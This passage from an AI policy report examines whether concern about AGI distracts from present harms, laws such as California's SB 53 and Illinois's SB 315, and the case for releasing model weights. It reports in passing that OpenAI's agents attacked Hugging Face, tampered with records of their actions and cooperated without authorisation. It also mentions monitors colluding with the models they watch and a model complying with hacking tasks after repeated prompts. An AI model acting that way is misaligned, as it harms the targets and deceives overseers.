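It is also unclear how much changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, bias had never been central, and the announcement only made this official. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was nevertheless "deeply concerned", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports. His worry makes sense whatever the cause, because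 someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit is no better off if the institute prioritised terrorism rather than superintelligence.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also dropped its chapter on bias, again without giving AGI as the reason. A focus on "security" and "the frontier" may take more attention away from some present harms than a focus on AGI does, because it attracts far less opposition.

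### Money and researchers

A proper test of whether attention to AGI takes research away from present harms would require yearly counts of grants, papers and job moves on each topic, before and after the spring of 2023. Nobody seems to have published such counts, and the few figures that exist support different conclusions.

Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They cite a 2023 overview on the forum LessWrong and give no comparable total for research on present harms. The sum is large for a field of this kind, but investors put 75 times as much, $25.2 billion, into generative AI in 2023 alone, according to a count that Swoboda and colleagues cite.

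The figure also doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor whose main aim is to prevent extinction might have spent it on reducing the risks from pandemics or nuclear weapons, in which case research on bias lost nothing. But research on bias would clearly lose if a university department moved a post from algorithmic fairness to alignment.

Some groups that work on present harms have continued to raise money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. The second grant is larger per year, but one grantee isn't enough evidence to judge funding across the field.

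Müller and Spielkamp looked at the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising on 29 August 2025. They found substantial hiring for work on what they call more speculative scenarios, and fewer openings for research on effects on society. They describe this as a qualitative inspection. It suggests what the two companies valued that month, but it doesn't show that work on AGI takes talent away from present harms, because a company that stopped hiring alignment researchers might hire more salespeople instead.

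### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

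A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the fear of AI and the nearly eightfold rise in investment from 2022 to 2023. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they usually are when governments regulate an industry, but tobacco and energy companies tended to play down the dangers of their products. AI companies also respond to present harms. Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians have acted on present harms too. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive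 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported by evidence. That seems right, but they come close to treating the lack of evidence as a refutation. Newsom's deepfake bills show that present harms got some attention, but the critics claim that these harms would have got more without the focus on AGI, and a list of bills can't test that. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer, as AlgorithmWatch does on the other side.

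Their best point, about the last premise, is that attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its other dangers, so time spent on extinction isn't necessarily taken from privacy. If a warning about superintelligence prompts a minister to set up an AI regulator, its staff may also investigate hiring tools. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this ineffective and want the effort to go elsewhere.

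### The reverse complaint

People who fear a catastrophe make the opposite accusation, that a focus on present harms delays preparation for severe ones. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Müller and Spielkamp quote to criticise them, write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". Price objects to commentators who treat existential risk as far off so that they can focus on immediate risks, and cites a *Washington Post* article that called it "a purely hypothetical risk".

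One strong argument for an early start is that governments are slow. Hung and colleagues found that several enacted measures took more than a year to go from proposal to law, and one took 664 days. At the pace METR measured from 2024, the length of task that AI can complete would double about seven times in 664 days. That increases the risk of waiting in the evidence dilemma from section 1.

The row on interacting agents shows a risk that legislators were late to address. By January 2026, only nine of the 684 federal documents mentioned it, and one covered it in detail. Six months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Hung and colleagues suggest that the risk got little coverage because the subject is new and highly technical and nobody has settled who is accountable when agents cause harm. Those reasons are enough to explain the gap, so it doesn't show that present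 harms distracted legislators.

So the reverse complaint has the same weakness as the original. The California veto is probably its best example, since Newsom argued that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. But he also worried about the burden on companies and might have vetoed the bill for that reason alone. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate harms, which could test whether such news makes people less worried about extinction, but their article concentrates on whether news about extinction makes people less worried about immediate harms.

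Both complaints also depend on a judgement about the risks. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is practically impossible will see any time a regulator spends on it as wasted, even if no other work suffers, while someone who gives it a 10% chance may feel the same way about a long hearing on whether chatbots are polite. *Why They Disagree* (2026) gives some reason to think that evidence could narrow this gap. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. The same was true of guests who disagreed about jobs.

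One podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of people who write risk reports, and speakers often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, better estimates of how likely each harm is would do more to settle the disagreement than more accusations of distraction.

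## Which measures reduce both kinds of risk, and which trade one for the other?

Two officials who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can still vote for the same law. One may want AI companies to report accidents because accidents hurt people today, and the other because a minor accident might be an early sign that people are losing control of AI. The more measures there are that reduce both risks, the less it matters which one a report puts first. Five common proposals could in principle reduce both.

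| Measure | Against a near-term harm | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Hospitals learn that a diagnostic tool misses strokes | Officials learn that agents evaded monitoring, before more capable ones do it |
| Independent audits | An outsider checks whether a hiring tool rejects more women | An outsider checks whether a developer tested for dangerous abilities and acted on the results |
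| Security of model weights | Criminals find it harder to steal a model and strip out its safeguards | A model finds it harder to copy itself to outside computers |
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can reveal that her company hid a data leak | She can reveal that it hid signs of deception in a new model |
| Resilience of critical services | A hospital keeps treating patients when its cloud supplier fails | It keeps treating patients when AI agents attack its computers |

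Of the five measures, resilience depends least on whose forecast is right. Paper records help a hospital whether its computers fail because of a bankrupt supplier, a criminal gang or a rogue AI agent, though they would be little use against a superintelligence that had already taken over. The other four measures depend on what the law requires companies to report, audit and protect.

### What the new laws cover

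California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law also extends whistleblower protection. It is a milder successor to the bill the governor vetoed in 2024 (section 9). Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, goes further than California's law by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

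SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't depend on AGI, so a legislator who thinks AGI is unrealistic could support it.

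But the definition excludes most of the harms in section 4. If criminals used cloned voices to steal $2 billion from a million pensioners, the act wouldn't apply, because people would be directing the fraud and no single incident would be large enough. Lost jobs don't count either, and the act leaves these harms to other laws.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported that the July attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. The attack could still qualify under one remaining heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents did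 try to tamper with records of what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California's law was already in force in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the two states' definitions as very similar.

A duty to report near misses, whatever harm they caused, would serve both camps better, but regulators would have many more reports to read and would need to share what they learned. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2029. That protects security details but won't help other companies avoid the same mistake soon after an incident.

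The audits, which begin in 2028, have a similar limit. Auditors check whether a company has complied with the law and its own safety framework, not whether a model is safe enough to release. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, even though the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on the result. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies concerned, since they all earn more than $500 million.

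The same act requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. This should make it harder for an employee to plant one of the hidden loyalties described in section 5, but a chief executive could presumably authorise the change. The act's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered a hidden loyalty would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

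Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments and incident reporting among the duties that the American state laws share with parts of the European Union's AI Act. The European law covers more kinds of harm. Its rules for high-risk uses, once they apply, will cover tools that screen job applicants, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses loss of control. European regulators could therefore use the same law against a biased hiring tool and an uncontrolled agent.

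### Tighter control or wider distribution?

Other measures reduce one danger and increase another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the main conflict in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Limiting who can use the best models and see the research behind them makes sense if the danger is a terrorist with a bioweapon. But if the danger is a small group that dominates everyone else, it makes sense to spread AI widely and make companies and governments reveal how they use it.

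The right balance also depends on the kind of misuse. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing software cheap and could give a small hospital a round-the-clock virtual security team. So he wants governments to put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees model restrictions mainly as a way to gain time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and checks on synthetic DNA orders.

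Attackers may still have the advantage for a while, as Barak accepts. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch AI's research on the subject, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned these fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would protect users from such attacks, whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent.

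Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This rule would prevent a government from using a vague fear of AI to reserve the best models for itself, but it works poorly for dangers that nobody can measure until it is too late. Barak also works for a company that profits from wide access to its models.

He also describes how controls on AI could cause a catastrophe. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, a frightened American government limits new models to laboratories and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each country hears rumours about the other's progress, and eventually one strikes first while it thinks it has the advantage. The scenario is conjectural and has many steps, but an assessor who asked only whether a restriction would stop terrorists could miss this kind of risk.

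Privacy poses a similar conflict. If a developer doesn't record what customers ask, a government can't seize the records, but the developer may not notice a customer who is designing a weapon. Barak proposes letting AI systems monitor the conversations under strict rules, with no access for people. This depends on the monitors not colluding with the models they monitor. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways nobody had authorised, but they had similar tasks and none was supposed to be monitoring the others.

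### Should developers release model weights?

The conflict is sharpest when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out the benefits of releasing them. Release reduces the dependence on a few suppliers described in section 5, lets a hospital keep patient data in-house and adapt the model to its work, and lets researchers do safety studies that require access to the weights.

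But releasing a model's weights removes most ways of stopping misuse. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once people have copies, it can do none of these things. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI didn't need to reverse the training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

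Open models can also help defenders. In the July attack, Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article thinks people overstate such benefits, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

If open models soon match closed ones, restrictions on closed models provide only brief protection. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks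 and one from November 2025 on the longer attacks.

| Measurement | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap has started to widen. The true gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may have run the open models on poor-quality services, which would exaggerate the difference.

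A sudden advance can also disrupt the pattern. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, but AISI warns that its results can't predict this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open model they had tested, but still far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards blocked none of the attacks. Limits on access to the American models probably gave defenders some extra time.

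The state laws may not cover the models that matter here. Illinois treats publishing weights as deployment, so a large developer would have to summarise its risk assessments first. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a seventeenth of that. Even Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below the threshold. A law that applied to models based on tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to administer but less likely to miss a capable model trained with relatively little computation.

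Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so there is a good case for delaying it when the model has new and dangerous abilities. Delay also preserves much of the benefit of release, because a bank that wants protection from its supplier only needs an open model good enough for the job. This argument won't satisfy people who fear a coup, since a group with exclusive use of the best models could do a lot in six months. They would want developers to share those models with several independent bodies, as Forethought recommends, which developers could do without publishing the weights. Withholding a model also achieves little if a rival has already released one that is just as dangerous.

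### Measures that mainly serve one side

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the wages they lose when they take a lower-paid job. A translator who earned $60,000 and now earns $40,000 might receive half the gap, or $10,000 a year, for a limited time. This would help her directly but wouldn't make an AI system easier to control. It might slightly reduce the risk of the larger crises in section 7, but that would be a poor reason to choose it over better security at a laboratory.

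A limit on the size of training runs, by contrast, could delay dangerous abilities and give safety researchers time to catch up, which Barak considers the best reason for a pause. But it wouldn't help a graduate whose prospective employer already uses an AI model. It could even make some near-term problems worse, because companies that couldn't build better models might compete harder to sell the ones they had, and the current leaders would be harder to overtake. Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from work on more capable models.

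### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that researchers concerned with near-term and long-term risks support the same policies for different reasons. Constitutional law calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement." It suits cases in which people need to act before they can settle their underlying disagreement. Countries agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way, each for its own reasons.

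Stix and Maas feared that public quarrels would lead officials to treat researchers as rival interest groups. They contrast a bitter 2003 dispute over nanotechnology, which turned the field into a caricature, with scientists' opposition to missile defences during the Cold War. Those scientists kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

SB 53 looks like a partial success for this approach. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. The law combines safety reports with plans for CalCompute, a public cloud platform meant to widen access to AI research, so it includes both control and distribution. It may have been closer to a bargain, in which each side accepted a part it cared less about, than to agreement on every measure.

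Agreement becomes harder when someone has to write the definitions. Both camps can support "reporting serious incidents", but one may want to count a thousand wrongly refused benefit claims and the other an agent that deceived its developer and harmed nobody. Stix and Maas warn against agreeing on vague principles and recommend concrete policies. The Illinois law shows why that is difficult, because legislators had to choose a threshold, and the threshold people choose depends on which harms they fear.

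Open weights are a harder case because even people who put present harms first disagree about them. Stix and Maas first suggested cooperating on precaution in publishing AI research that people could misuse. They expected some people to support this because of crime and disinformation, and others because of long-term dangers from openly developed advanced AI. But someone whose main near-term concern is the power of a few companies has a strong reason to want more openness.

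Stix and Maas also acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Two camps may support a measure without noticing that one of them would drop it under certain conditions. New evidence or a limited budget could expose the difference. If Illinois could pay for only ten inspectors, the two camps would have to decide how many should visit AI laboratories and how many should examine the tools that employers use to reject job applicants.
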